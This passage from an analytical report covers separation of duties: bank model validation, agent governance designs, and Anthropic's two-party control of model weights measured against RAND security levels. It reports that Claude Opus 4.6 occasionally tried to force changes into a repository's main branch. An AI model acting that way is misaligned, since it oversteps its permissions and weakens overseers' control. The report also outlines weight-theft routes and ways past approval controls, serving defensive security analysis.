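A UK government service that lends temporary cloud accounts has a much more exact rule. According to CDDO's *Approver System* (2026), software scores each request against 19 rules, approves it if the total is below 20, and otherwise sends it to a person with the full score attached. A first-time user adds 5 points, and a verified government email domain subtracts 5. Every $10 of budget adds a point, as does every eight hours requested. A council employee's first request, for $50 over 24 hours, would normally score 8 and be approved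 automatically. If she asked for $200 instead, the score would be 23 and a person would decide.

Exact rules are easier to audit, but anyone who knows the threshold can stay under it by making several smaller requests. The UK service discourages this by adding points for frequent requests. CSC also grades requests for computing time. According to its *How to apply for billing units*, CSC grants the smallest applications instantly, a member of staff handles larger ones in two to three days, and a committee that meets every three weeks considers the largest. CSC's *Resource allocation* adds a waiting period of 7 days after a small grant and 21 days after a medium or large one, so a project can't quickly assemble a large allocation out of small ones. The AI Sandbox would need a similar safeguard if it extended automatic approval to computing time.

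Exceptions need as much care as the threshold. The UK software subtracts 100 points for members of a pre-approved group, which almost guarantees approval. Anyone who can add people to that group is in effect an approver, even if they never see a request. The service logs changes to the group, and if the software can't check someone's membership, it treats them as an ordinary applicant.

### Where the roles conflict

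Waseem and colleagues forbid the most obvious of the conflicting pairs ranked earlier, requester and approver, so no user may both request and approve a new account, a dataset or a quota change. But they don't say who should approve an organisation administrator's own requests. A small company with one administrator would have to stop work, appoint a second one, or quietly ask a colleague to submit the request. The platform operator could approve these requests instead, since it has no stake in the project.

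A conflict between approver and operator, another of the highest-priority pairs, is harder to rule out. The organisation administrator is both accountable and responsible for datasets, quotas and releases, and nobody else is specifically assigned to carry out her decisions. The conflict largely disappears if the software makes each change automatically, exactly as approved.

The platform operator also has a conflict of interest, because it would audit the security and compliance of the systems it runs. It would do this at least twice a year and report to the steering group, which may commission an outside audit but doesn't have to. Requiring one would be a cheap improvement.

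### Does the organisation administrator have too much power?

The administrator helps approve new users and has the main say over datasets, computing quotas and releases. She also helps produce the evidence for compliance audits, including evidence about her own decisions. She and one cooperative PI could take a project from its first dataset to its release, with everyone else only consulted or informed.

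By default, the organisation that contributes a dataset is its controller under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so it is legally answerable for how the data is used. It would therefore be odd to let another company's employee accept the data on its behalf. The platform also keeps organisations apart, so a careless administrator should mostly harm her own employer. That protection is weaker in joint projects, where a partner's data may be in the same workspace.

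Still, the organisation can keep these decisions without giving them all to one person. The most valuable split would be to have one administrator accept data and another sign off the release, because the release is the last chance to notice that a dataset should never have been accepted. Either of them can handle computing quotas, since a bad decision there mostly wastes money. Waseem and colleagues plan to let each organisation set its own approval chain, which would make this split possible but would also let anyone who can edit the chain remove the split.

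### Can compliance staff refuse?

The matrix gives security and compliance staff only an advisory role in decisions about new users, datasets, quotas and releases. If they objected to the patient records, the administrator could still approve them.

The written policies give the staff more power over sensitive data. Before a project starts, they review compliance documents and, with the data protection officer, sign off the requirements for impact assessments, which must also be complete by then. They could therefore veto a project by withholding a signature, provided the software won't start the project without one. Waseem and colleagues don't say whether it would, or who decides if the administrator insists. The staff can only advise on ordinary company datasets that don't require an assessment.

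Security and compliance staff lead the response to incidents, which can include revoking credentials and blocking exports. This leaves them better placed to contain a leak than to prevent one. A simple fix would be to require a compliance decision for sensitive datasets and for releases that use them. Their input on everything else would remain advisory so that they don't become a bottleneck.

### What the researchers tested and learned

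GPT Lab tested the access controls by hand. Testers tried to perform administrative actions without the right role, open another organisation's resources and use AI services without permission. The software blocked these attempts, and the testers checked that the logs had recorded the security events. This is reasonable evidence that the basic role and organisation checks work.

Waseem and colleagues don't report testing whether a legitimate approver could approve her own request. Blocking that requires dynamic separation, which here means checking that the approver is not the requester. Two of the checks they name, `requireRole` and `requireOrganizationAccess`, appear to verify that someone is an administrator and belongs to the right organisation. An administrator approving her own request would pass both. The main application has no comprehensive automated tests, so even if it does compare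 the approver with the requester, a later change could remove the comparison without anyone noticing.

The prototype's logs also fall short of the technical report's design, which calls for records that nobody can alter, kept for at least twelve months. The prototype keeps its audit records in SQLite, a database stored as a single file, and the researchers describe no mechanism to stop someone with write access to that file from editing them. The development version logged events differently from the deployed one, and the team had to reconcile the two. Staff install updates manually. The technical report proposes peer review for infrastructure changes, but the matrix has no row for changes to the platform's own code, which contains the approval rules.

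The researchers' main practical lesson is to put access checks in the layer that every request passes through and apply them to every function, because a single omission leaves a gap. They also found that the people they worked with cared more about audit trails and visible approvals than about advanced AI features. That is plausible for companies deciding whether to share data, but it comes from the researchers' observations in a project with three companies and a coordinator, not from a measured comparison.

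The researchers say the platform is not a regulatory sandbox under the EU AI Act, which would need supervision by a public authority and a formally agreed plan. They also did not measure the burden of their controls. Nobody yet knows how long an approval on the platform takes, what share of requests could safely skip human review, or how often an administrator would refuse a request.

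## Developers, validators and auditors of models in banks

On the AI Sandbox, security and compliance staff have a mostly advisory role in decisions about a dataset or a release. Large banks give more power to the people who check their models. A bank might use a model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and a separate team of validators normally tests the model before lenders rely on it. Internal auditors later examine whether the developers and validators did their jobs. This is one of the oldest working systems of its kind. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued a bulletin on model validation in May 2000, according to a copy of a later OCC announcement on QuantNet, a finance forum.

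### Effective challenge in the 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, replaced that bulletin with broader guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money through a wrong or misused model. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number; its OCC number was 2011-12. The Federal Reserve intended it for all banking organisations it supervised, with the effort adjusted to each one's size and complexity.

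The guidance centered on "effective challenge", which OCC (2011) linked to validation, strong governance and internal audit. Effective challenge meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The regulators thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus rises with the volume of lending, lacks competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore their objections. Access controls can ensure that the validator and the developer are different people, but they can't give the validator the right incentives, competence or influence.

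Under the 2011 guidance, validators generally had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could run some of the validation tests, as long as someone independent critically reviewed the work.

Internal auditors checked whether the bank's whole system for managing model risk worked, including whether validators did their reviews on time and whether anyone acted on the results. They were not supposed to validate the model again.

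### The rules in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version of SR 11-7 the same day, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined both agencies in issuing the replacement.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge. The people who perform it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

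The agencies now put less weight on where validators sit in the organisation. They write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still want banks to deal with conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between development and validation groups, but give them more freedom to decide how.

The guidance is also voluntary. The agencies expect it to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

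The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers other AI models, so it applies to a bank's neural network for scoring loan applications but not to a chatbot that summarises the same applications for a loan officer, although the summary could affect the decision just as much. For excluded systems, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management. The agencies promised to request information about banks' use of AI, but CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) still described that request as planned.

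The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for examining banks' use of AI. In the framework itself, OCC (2026) suggests that uses with graver consequences may need more independent validation and more direct human oversight. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, because the risk depends on the damage an agent could do rather than on its sophistication. The framework also covers internal audit and independent challenge.

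Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC's framework sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, but shows them what an examiner may ask. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already raising AI governance and kill switches in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

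None of these documents requires a bank to appoint a separate validator for a generative model or an agent. An unofficial guide for financial firms, *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, recommends still applying the 2011 principles to such systems. This is a sensible internal policy, but the guide also suggests describing those principles to examiners as the most recent applicable guidance. The regulators have withdrawn them, so it would be more accurate for a bank to call them its own standard.

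### The three lines of defence

Banks often describe the division of work as three lines of defence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies them in the OCC's guidelines for large banks as front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The first line takes risks in the course of business, the second sets limits and oversees those risks, and the third tests whether the other two are working. The auditor belongs in the third line, but the five roles the auditor checks do not fit exactly into the first two.

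| Line | Work on a model | Roles usually found there |
|---|---|---|
| Front line units | Propose, build, deploy and use it | Requester, operator, sometimes the approver |
| Independent risk management | Validate it, set conditions and check compliance | Compliance officer, often the approver |
| Internal audit | Test whether the other two lines did their work | Auditor |

Security analysts may work in the first or second line. A team that watches logs all day may belong to the technology department, which is in the first line, while a smaller group in the second line oversees it. Validators are specialists who give evidence to the approver and, in some banks, also approve the model.

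The three lines separate departments, so they divide work more coarsely than the rules on conflicting roles do. The requester, operator and security analyst could all work in the first line. A bank could have three well-staffed lines and still let one engineer get one version of a model approved, deploy another and close the resulting alert. Banks therefore also need to separate permissions within each line.

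The OCC's guidelines apply mainly to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. OCC (2025) proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only the largest banks covered automatically. KPMG, an accounting firm, notes that the OCC also asked whether it should remove or adjust any of the three lines' responsibilities. Separately from those guidelines, the Federal Reserve calls an independent internal audit function an essential element of a large institution's resilience.

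### Why the author of a rule shouldn't test it

A compliance officer can check whether other people follow a rule, even one she wrote, but she shouldn't test whether her own rule works.

Suppose she writes a rule that developers must test each credit model for unfair treatment of "applicants", meaning people who submit a complete application. The bank's website uses the same model earlier, to discourage some visitors from applying. When she tests her rule, she samples complete applications and finds that developers ran the fairness test every time. This result is correct, but neither the rule nor the sample covers visitors who left the website without applying, because she used the same definition of "applicants" for both.

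She also has a reason not to look much further, since a serious gap would reflect badly on her work. An auditor could instead start from the possible harm, asking where the model affects people and checking whether the rule covers all of those places. The 2026 guidance supports this division. Internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, as well as whether staff carry out its policies.

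The compliance officer should still explain her rule to the auditor and may help repair it, but she should not choose the sample, edit the findings or decide when the bank has fixed the problem.

### One credit model from proposal to audit

Suppose the head of card lending at a large bank wants a model that estimates an applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. As the requester, she states that the model's purpose is to help decide on new credit cards with limits of up to $5,000. Everyone later in the process can then check the model against that purpose.

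A developer can edit the training code. She trains the model on past customers and tests it on customers and months she left out of the training data. A data team keeps a further sample that only the validator can open.

The validator can read the code, data and documentation but can't change the model. She first checks the model's conceptual soundness, the regulators' term for whether its design makes sense. She notices that the records include only people the bank accepted in the past. Nobody knows whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so the model may be unreliable for applicants like them.

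She then compares the model's predictions with what happened. In her reserved sample, the model gave each of 10,000 customers a 2% chance of default, so about 200 should have defaulted, but 310 did. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14 customers, and a gap of 110, almost eight times that, would be far too large to be chance. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so she looks at other periods before concluding that the model is at fault.

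After the developer corrects the model, the validator tests it again on new data, because the results from the first sample have influenced the design.

A committee from outside card lending approves the model for cards with limits up to $5,000 and requires a monitoring report every quarter. A compliance officer checks that the model complies with fair lending law. The operator deploys the version whose fingerprint appears in the validator's report. Neither the developer nor the validator has permission to deploy it.

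After six months, a manager asks to use the model for car loans. Under the guidance, a new use brings extra risk and calls for further analysis, so the request goes back to the validator. The bank should let only the card system call the model, because otherwise the manager could avoid this review by connecting the car-loan system directly. If the bank grants an emergency exception before validation, the permission should expire on a set date.

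The following year, without rebuilding the model, the auditor checks that the validator's report came before the model's first use, that the live model's fingerprint matches the approved one, and that someone other than the developer closed the finding about the 310 defaults. She also looks for cases where managers overruled a validator and reads their reasons. She records a finding if the developer's account had permission to edit the validation report, even if nobody used that permission.

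### Does independence work?

Some of the best-documented evidence comes from the London Whale affair at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7, the bank's model reviewers approved a new model for calculating value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period. The bank's Chief Investment Office had developed the model to measure its own trades, and the model roughly halved the office's reported risk. The office went on to lose about $6 billion.

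JPMorgan's internal task force reported in January 2013 that the review had been less rigorous than it should have been. The reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the Chief Investment Office. They missed a spreadsheet formula that divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved each result.

The reviewers were organisationally separate from the developers but relied on their evidence. This case shows that separation can fail, but not how often it succeeds, because successes are less visible. A validator's decision to stop a bad model is recorded in an internal report, whereas a failure to stop one may lead to a Senate inquiry. The loss is also not a measure of what better validation would have saved, since the model did not make the trades.

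Studies of accounting controls cover more companies but are less closely related to model validation. In 2005 Weili Ge and Sarah McVay examined 261 US companies that disclosed serious weaknesses in their internal controls. Poor separation of duties was among the common problems, and the weaknesses tended to occur where companies devoted too few resources to accounting. In 2008 Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that companies with control deficiencies had less reliable accounting estimates, and that reliability improved at companies whose auditors confirmed that the deficiencies had been fixed. That improvement is better evidence that controls affect reliability than a comparison between companies would be. However, a company that fixes its controls may hire better accountants at the same time, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of separating duties.

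The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 1,921 fraud cases for its 2024 *Report to the Nations*. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 32% of cases and an override of existing controls in 19%. The second figure matters for banks with elaborate procedures, because in those cases a control existed and someone got around it. The percentages don't show how likely fraud is at a company with a given control, since the survey includes only companies where fraud was found, and investigators judged the main weakness after the event.

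The evidence supports independent checking but doesn't measure how much it helps. The JPMorgan case is the most useful for designing a process because the lesson is one a bank can act on. Validators should run their own tests on data the developers didn't choose.

### Cost, dependence and empty procedure

Banks have long complained about the cost of model risk rules. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government to balance prudent controls against the benefits of adopting AI. The 2026 guidance largely does this by tying effort to materiality, meaning how much the bank relies on a model and for what. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes in its use. The OCC had already told small banks that they needn't validate every model annually.

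That is a good answer for a model that forecasts demand for office paper. It is weaker when the bank misjudges a model's materiality, and the people who want to use the model benefit from a low rating. Someone outside the requesting team should therefore confirm the rating, which takes far less work than a full validation.

A second objection is that validators depend on developers for knowledge. The developer knows why she dropped certain records and which assumptions worried her, and an outsider may never think to ask. The problem is worse with a model from a supplier, since the bank may not receive its code or training data. The validator can reduce this dependence without joining the development team by building a simple alternative model, comparing its predictions with those of the developer's model and investigating the cases where they differ. The validator can also compare predictions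 with real outcomes, which requires no knowledge of the code. But these methods need people with skills close to the developer's, and such people are expensive.

The agencies' new wording reflects a third worry, that a bank's separate validation department may examine very little, and JPMorgan's experience shows that this worry is justified. But an examiner can confirm from an organisation chart and a list of permissions that a validator doesn't report to the developer, while judging whether a review was rigorous takes days and considerable expertise. A bank that loosens this separation should therefore expect to produce more evidence of rigour, such as models that validators rejected, changes they required and disputes they won. A department that has approved two hundred models without any conditions has probably not challenged any of them.

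### Carrying the separation over to AI agents

Software agents can now propose changes that employees once proposed, and some designers have adapted the banks' division of work to these agents. *Access Control and Segregation of Duties*, an unofficial guide for financial firms, requires more separation for riskier agents. An agent for one employee's personal use needs none. If a team shares the agent, different people must create and approve it. If it serves the whole enterprise, four different people must create, review, approve and deploy it.

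The guide also warns that restrictions on user groups may not apply to automated programs. Many companies grant roles through these groups, but a program may log in with its own credentials and belong to none of them. The guide recommends listing and reviewing these programs' permissions separately each quarter.

Two proposals from 2026 build role separation into the software that governs agents. The first, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), divides a company's systems into layers. Agents reason and propose actions in one layer, a second decides whether to permit each action, and a third issues the authorisation. A checkpoint verifies the authorisation before the action is carried out. An agent could therefore propose replacing a credit model but couldn't authorise the replacement.

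Goujon argues that, if the deciding layer receives trustworthy information, no other layer can widen the set of permitted actions on its own. This claim rests on reasoning about a design, and the book reports no empirical results. Goujon leaves the governance of model risk in banks to future work.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a reference design that separates writing a policy from evaluating and enforcing it. The software checks an agent's request against a set of policies and returns a decision, along with any obligations attached to it. For example, if an agent asks to put a new credit model into use, the software could permit the request on condition that a human approves it and the system records the approval. The paper also includes a method for benchmarking such systems.

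Under both designs, a bank must still decide who holds which role. Anyone who can edit the policy Π can remove the requirement for human approval, so the bank should not let that person also audit it. This is the same conflict the compliance officer faces, with the added danger that software immediately applies a mistaken rule to every request.

The bank also has to decide what a proposing agent may see. An agent can produce a hundred versions of a credit model in an afternoon and keep the one with the best test score. If all hundred are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, from selection alone. Versions tested on the same customers share some of their errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

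A human validator should therefore test the chosen version on data that the agent has never been able to read, and decide herself whether to promote it. The agent shouldn't receive the test scores either, because if it can keep submitting versions and getting their scores, it can gradually fit its models to the hidden data without reading it.

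## Two-party control of model weights at Anthropic

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, requires a second employee to agree before anyone gets access to its model weights. It does this because companies that build the most capable AI models have more to fear from read access than a bank does when it lets a validator read a credit model, which she is unlikely to steal.

### Why weights need tighter limits

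In 2024, the US research organisation RAND set out the case for restricting access to model weights after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Training is the expensive part of making a model. RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, at a price RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can use the model for anything.

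Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's design, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Most people who work with the weights also don't need to read the files. They need to run the model or train it on new examples, and a program can do either without showing anyone the weights.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some need no insider help, such as exploiting unpatched software. Others involve employees, such as bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. RAND found evidence that attackers had used most of the 38 against real organisations. The experts disagreed about many of the more exotic methods but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

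### What RAND asks at each level

RAND grouped defences into five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures on access and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and a log records which account used it and when |
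| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, and employees log in with hardware keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Nobody has permanent access, few people have any, and two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | No individual or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval |
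| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, and several people approve any data leaving an isolated network |

RAND's proposed limits on insiders begin at SL3. At SL2 the whole development team may have access, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to such a system. At SL3 RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

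These caps matter even more when access requires two people. If everyone in a group of 100 can approve everyone else's requests, 4,950 pairs could conspire. A group of 20 has only 190 such pairs, so cutting the group by four-fifths reduces the number of pairs by about 96%.

RAND also suggests limiting what people can do once they have access, for example by giving each approved researcher an allowance of 1 gigabyte of output a month. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and a thief can shrink them to a quarter of that size with only a modest loss of quality. A researcher who used her whole allowance for theft would need 250 months, or almost 21 years. Two researchers would need more than ten years, and fifty, RAND's example of a cap on such accounts, would need five months. RAND advises companies to assume that thieves will find ways to shrink the weights further, and to set tighter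 limits.

Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limits on output stop thieves or mostly hinder researchers. RAND's figures are a compromise between these views, and RAND presents them as a starting point rather than a tested standard.

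### Secrets that fit in a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI models better. It lists 44 ways to steal these insights, including some that hardly matter for weights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a former employee into conversation.

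The proposal leaves the levels for weights in place and adds five levels for insights. A company could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. For insights, level 2 introduces role-based access control, level 3 adds privileged access that the company grants only when someone needs it, and level 4 requires two people or a team for the most sensitive insights.

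An approval rule is less effective for insights because they may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. A limit on outgoing data won't catch them, and employees still remember what they read after their access expires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, so that few people know all of any valuable technique. They also warn that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal a technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

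Controls on model weights also protect some research insights, because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques behind the model. But a company that restricts access to its weights while letting every engineer read its research notes has protected only part of what a competitor would want.

### How Anthropic's control works

Anthropic's version of two-party control appears in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs access to model weights goes through four steps:

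1. She proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that she must have with her.
2. She gives a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time she makes it.
4. She gets access for a limited period, after which it ends automatically.

Software enforces these steps, so she can't skip one by asking an administrator for a favour unless the administrator can change the software. Automatic expiry matters because people rarely hand back permissions they no longer need. If fifty engineers each need the weights for one day a month, permanent access would give a thief fifty useful accounts to attack at any moment. Access that expires after a day would reduce that to two or three.

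Anthropic has not published who may act as the second person, how long access lasts or what the second person sees before deciding. These details determine how effective the control is. An approver on the requester's team will understand the request better, but may find it awkward to refuse a colleague or a manager.

The employee is both requester and operator, one of the high-priority pairs in the earlier ranking of conflicting roles. She could get approval to investigate a fault and then copy the files instead. RAND's restricted interfaces leave much less opportunity for this, because employees can only run approved operations on the weights.

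### One stolen account, one dishonest employee, two accomplices

Two-party control is strongest against a stolen account. Suppose an attacker tricks an engineer into revealing her password. He still lacks her security key, and even with the key he would have to write a convincing request and get a real employee to approve it. His best chance is to infect her laptop and wait until she has legitimate access, but then he has to finish before that access expires.

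An attacker who controls two employees' machines could send a request from one and approve it from the other. RAND considers a similar attack on code at SL4, where someone uses several stolen devices to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. It proposes delaying such changes by at least 24 hours so that others have time to notice. A company could apply the same delay to unusual requests for weights, though this would hinder engineers repairing a live product.

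A dishonest employee can't open the weights alone. She has to lie to a colleague and leave a record of the lie under her own name, which may deter her. But if her job regularly requires the weights, she doesn't need to lie about why she wants them. She can make an honest-looking request, get the usual approval and misuse the access.

Much of the protection from two-party control depends on how carefully the second person reads requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some reason for concern, though its evidence comes from a different kind of approval. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code, a programming agent that usually asks for permission before running a command the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thinks the likely reason is that almost every command is harmless, so people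 stop looking closely.

Requests for weights are probably rarer, and employees presumably take them more seriously. Even so, an approver may never see a dishonest one. A company could keep approvers alert by occasionally sending them fake requests with obvious flaws and recording how many they approve.

As in the formal model, two employees who conspire can satisfy every step of the control. The company then has to rely on limits on outgoing data, logs that neither employee can alter, and having few pairs of employees who could conspire. It can also require the approver to come from another team, which makes it harder for a dishonest employee to choose a friend as the approver.

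### Code changes and outgoing data

An employee who can edit a program that already reads the weights can get them without requesting access. Anthropic therefore tightened its rules for the code repositories that hold weights and security systems. It requires extra reviews for some changes, assigns each critical part of the code to a team, and makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically. A signature shows whose key was used, so an engineer can't easily submit a change under a colleague's name.

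Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but the company has to decide correctly which files are less sensitive. A file that sets the address for error reports may look trivial, but someone could edit it to send those reports to a server outside the company.

At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule, such as a command that forces a change through. Anthropic describes extra reviews on "some changes", so it is unclear whether it meets that standard. Forced changes are a practical concern, because Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had very occasionally tried to force changes into the main branch of a repository.

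The other companion control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic considers it the more experimental of its measures. It relies on the weights being large. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take 185 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice it.

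Anthropic hasn't published its limits, which it called preliminary in May 2025. It expected eventually to lower them enough that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. Because this control doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, it is the only one of the three that works equally well against a stolen account, a dishonest employee and a conspiracy, as long as no conspirator can raise the limit.

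### The people outside the threat model

Anthropic introduced these measures as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. It activated them in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls in the whole programme. It aimed to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees.

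The policy divided the risk from insiders in two:

- **Basic insider risk** comes from someone who has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights.
- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from someone who has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated insiders out of scope. It defines the two groups only by their access, so a careless engineer who is allowed to request the weights counts as sophisticated, and a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as basic.

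Everyone entitled to use two-party control could request access, which made them sophisticated insiders by definition. Anthropic claimed that the control would help stop an outsider with an engineer's account or a salesperson trying to pass as an engineer, but did not claim that it adequately protected against the engineers themselves.

Despite the exclusion, she still had to use her key, give a reason and find an approver, and the limits on outgoing data still applied to her. Anthropic could reasonably decline to promise something it wasn't sure it could deliver, and it said at the time that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But it added the exclusion to its policy on 14 May 2025, narrowing its promise shortly before the protections came into force.

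ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND designed SL3 to stop disgruntled employees as well as criminal groups, and many of its measures restrict people who already have authorised access. A company could meet Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 security without meeting SL3's requirements for insider threats. Anthropic's security staffing is close to what RAND suggests for SL3, which is a security team of at least 5% of employees. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its staff worked in security and related roles.

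### Do data-centre staff count as insiders?

Customers can use Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run on computers outside Anthropic's offices. In late 2025, critics publicly argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. They reasoned that if a senior executive at a cloud company ordered one of its own such teams to extract the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines, and the company would control the entry logs. The critics thought an attempt unlikely, but Anthropic's promise did not exclude unlikely attackers.

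Anthropic staff replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. One also argued that the scenario was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders. The critics answered that hardly anyone would read "insider" to include executives of other companies, some of which compete with Anthropic.

The discussion then exposed a problem with the definition. The policy referred to access to *systems that process* model weights, which many data-centre workers might have. The Anthropic employee had understood it to mean *authorised access to the weights*, which very few of them would have. Under the employee's reading, Anthropic has promised to stop a technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to see the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic could do this, but hadn't personally checked the controls at each provider.

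Others disagreed about whether the theft was technically possible. Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff have no administrative access to customers' data, and an outside security firm has reviewed the design. This is a good defense against a technician logging in, but a less convincing one against a skilled team that takes the hardware apart. RAND noted in 2024 that the technology for protecting data while a graphics processor is using it did not yet defend against physical attacks.

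The critics were right that a promise that depends on who counts as an insider should define the term. They didn't show that anyone could carry out the theft, and a cloud company that tried would risk prosecution and losing its customers' trust. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders and approval for access to deployed models. RAND's SL3 is stricter and gives third-party services no access to the weights. Contractors raise a related question about who counts as an insider, and incidents in 2026 made it a practical one for Anthropic.

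### The account in February 2026

Anthropic described its weight security again in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model. By then, the requirement for a second employee's approval covered "other sensitive resources" as well as weights. Anthropic removed part of this entry from the public version for safety reasons. It planned to publish a new risk report every three to six months, so the details may change quickly.

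Several other controls on the list make a stolen account less useful:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud accounts with special privileges must log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even if the password and other credentials are valid.
- Technical restrictions stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the protected area.

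The storage restriction is the most useful of these against a dishonest employee, since she already has an approved device and works on an approved network. The hourly login limits how long a thief can use a stolen session, but an employee could log in again each hour without a colleague checking or approving what she is doing.

Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state hackers who use previously unknown flaws. It said that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". It also continued to define these insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and didn't settle whether a cloud provider's staff could be insiders.

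Earlier versions of the policy behind the report listed specific controls required for each safety level, an approach Anthropic came to consider too rigid. Version 3, in force by February 2026, keeps the levels as descriptions of how strong the protection should be. Anthropic can therefore replace an outdated control without rewriting the policy, but outsiders have a less definite list to hold the company to.

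### What other developers disclose

OpenAI described a similar system in June 2024, almost a year before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Its employees needed approval from more than one party to access storage containing model weights, and their access expired unless someone renewed it. OpenAI also restricted the internet addresses to which its research systems could send data. Like Anthropic, it didn't publish how many people had access or how often approvers refused requests.

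Google DeepMind has been more specific about goals than about procedures. Its Frontier Safety Framework, updated twice in 2025, uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. This makes its targets easier to compare with outside advice than targets on Anthropic's own scale. But readers can't tell from an SL3 target whether the company has reached it, or whether it takes one person or two to access the weights.

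In a 2025 paper on the safety of advanced AI, Google DeepMind also applied access control to the models themselves. It suggested treating a model that might have harmful aims somewhat like an employee the company can't fully trust, with restricted permissions and monitoring.

### What outsiders can verify

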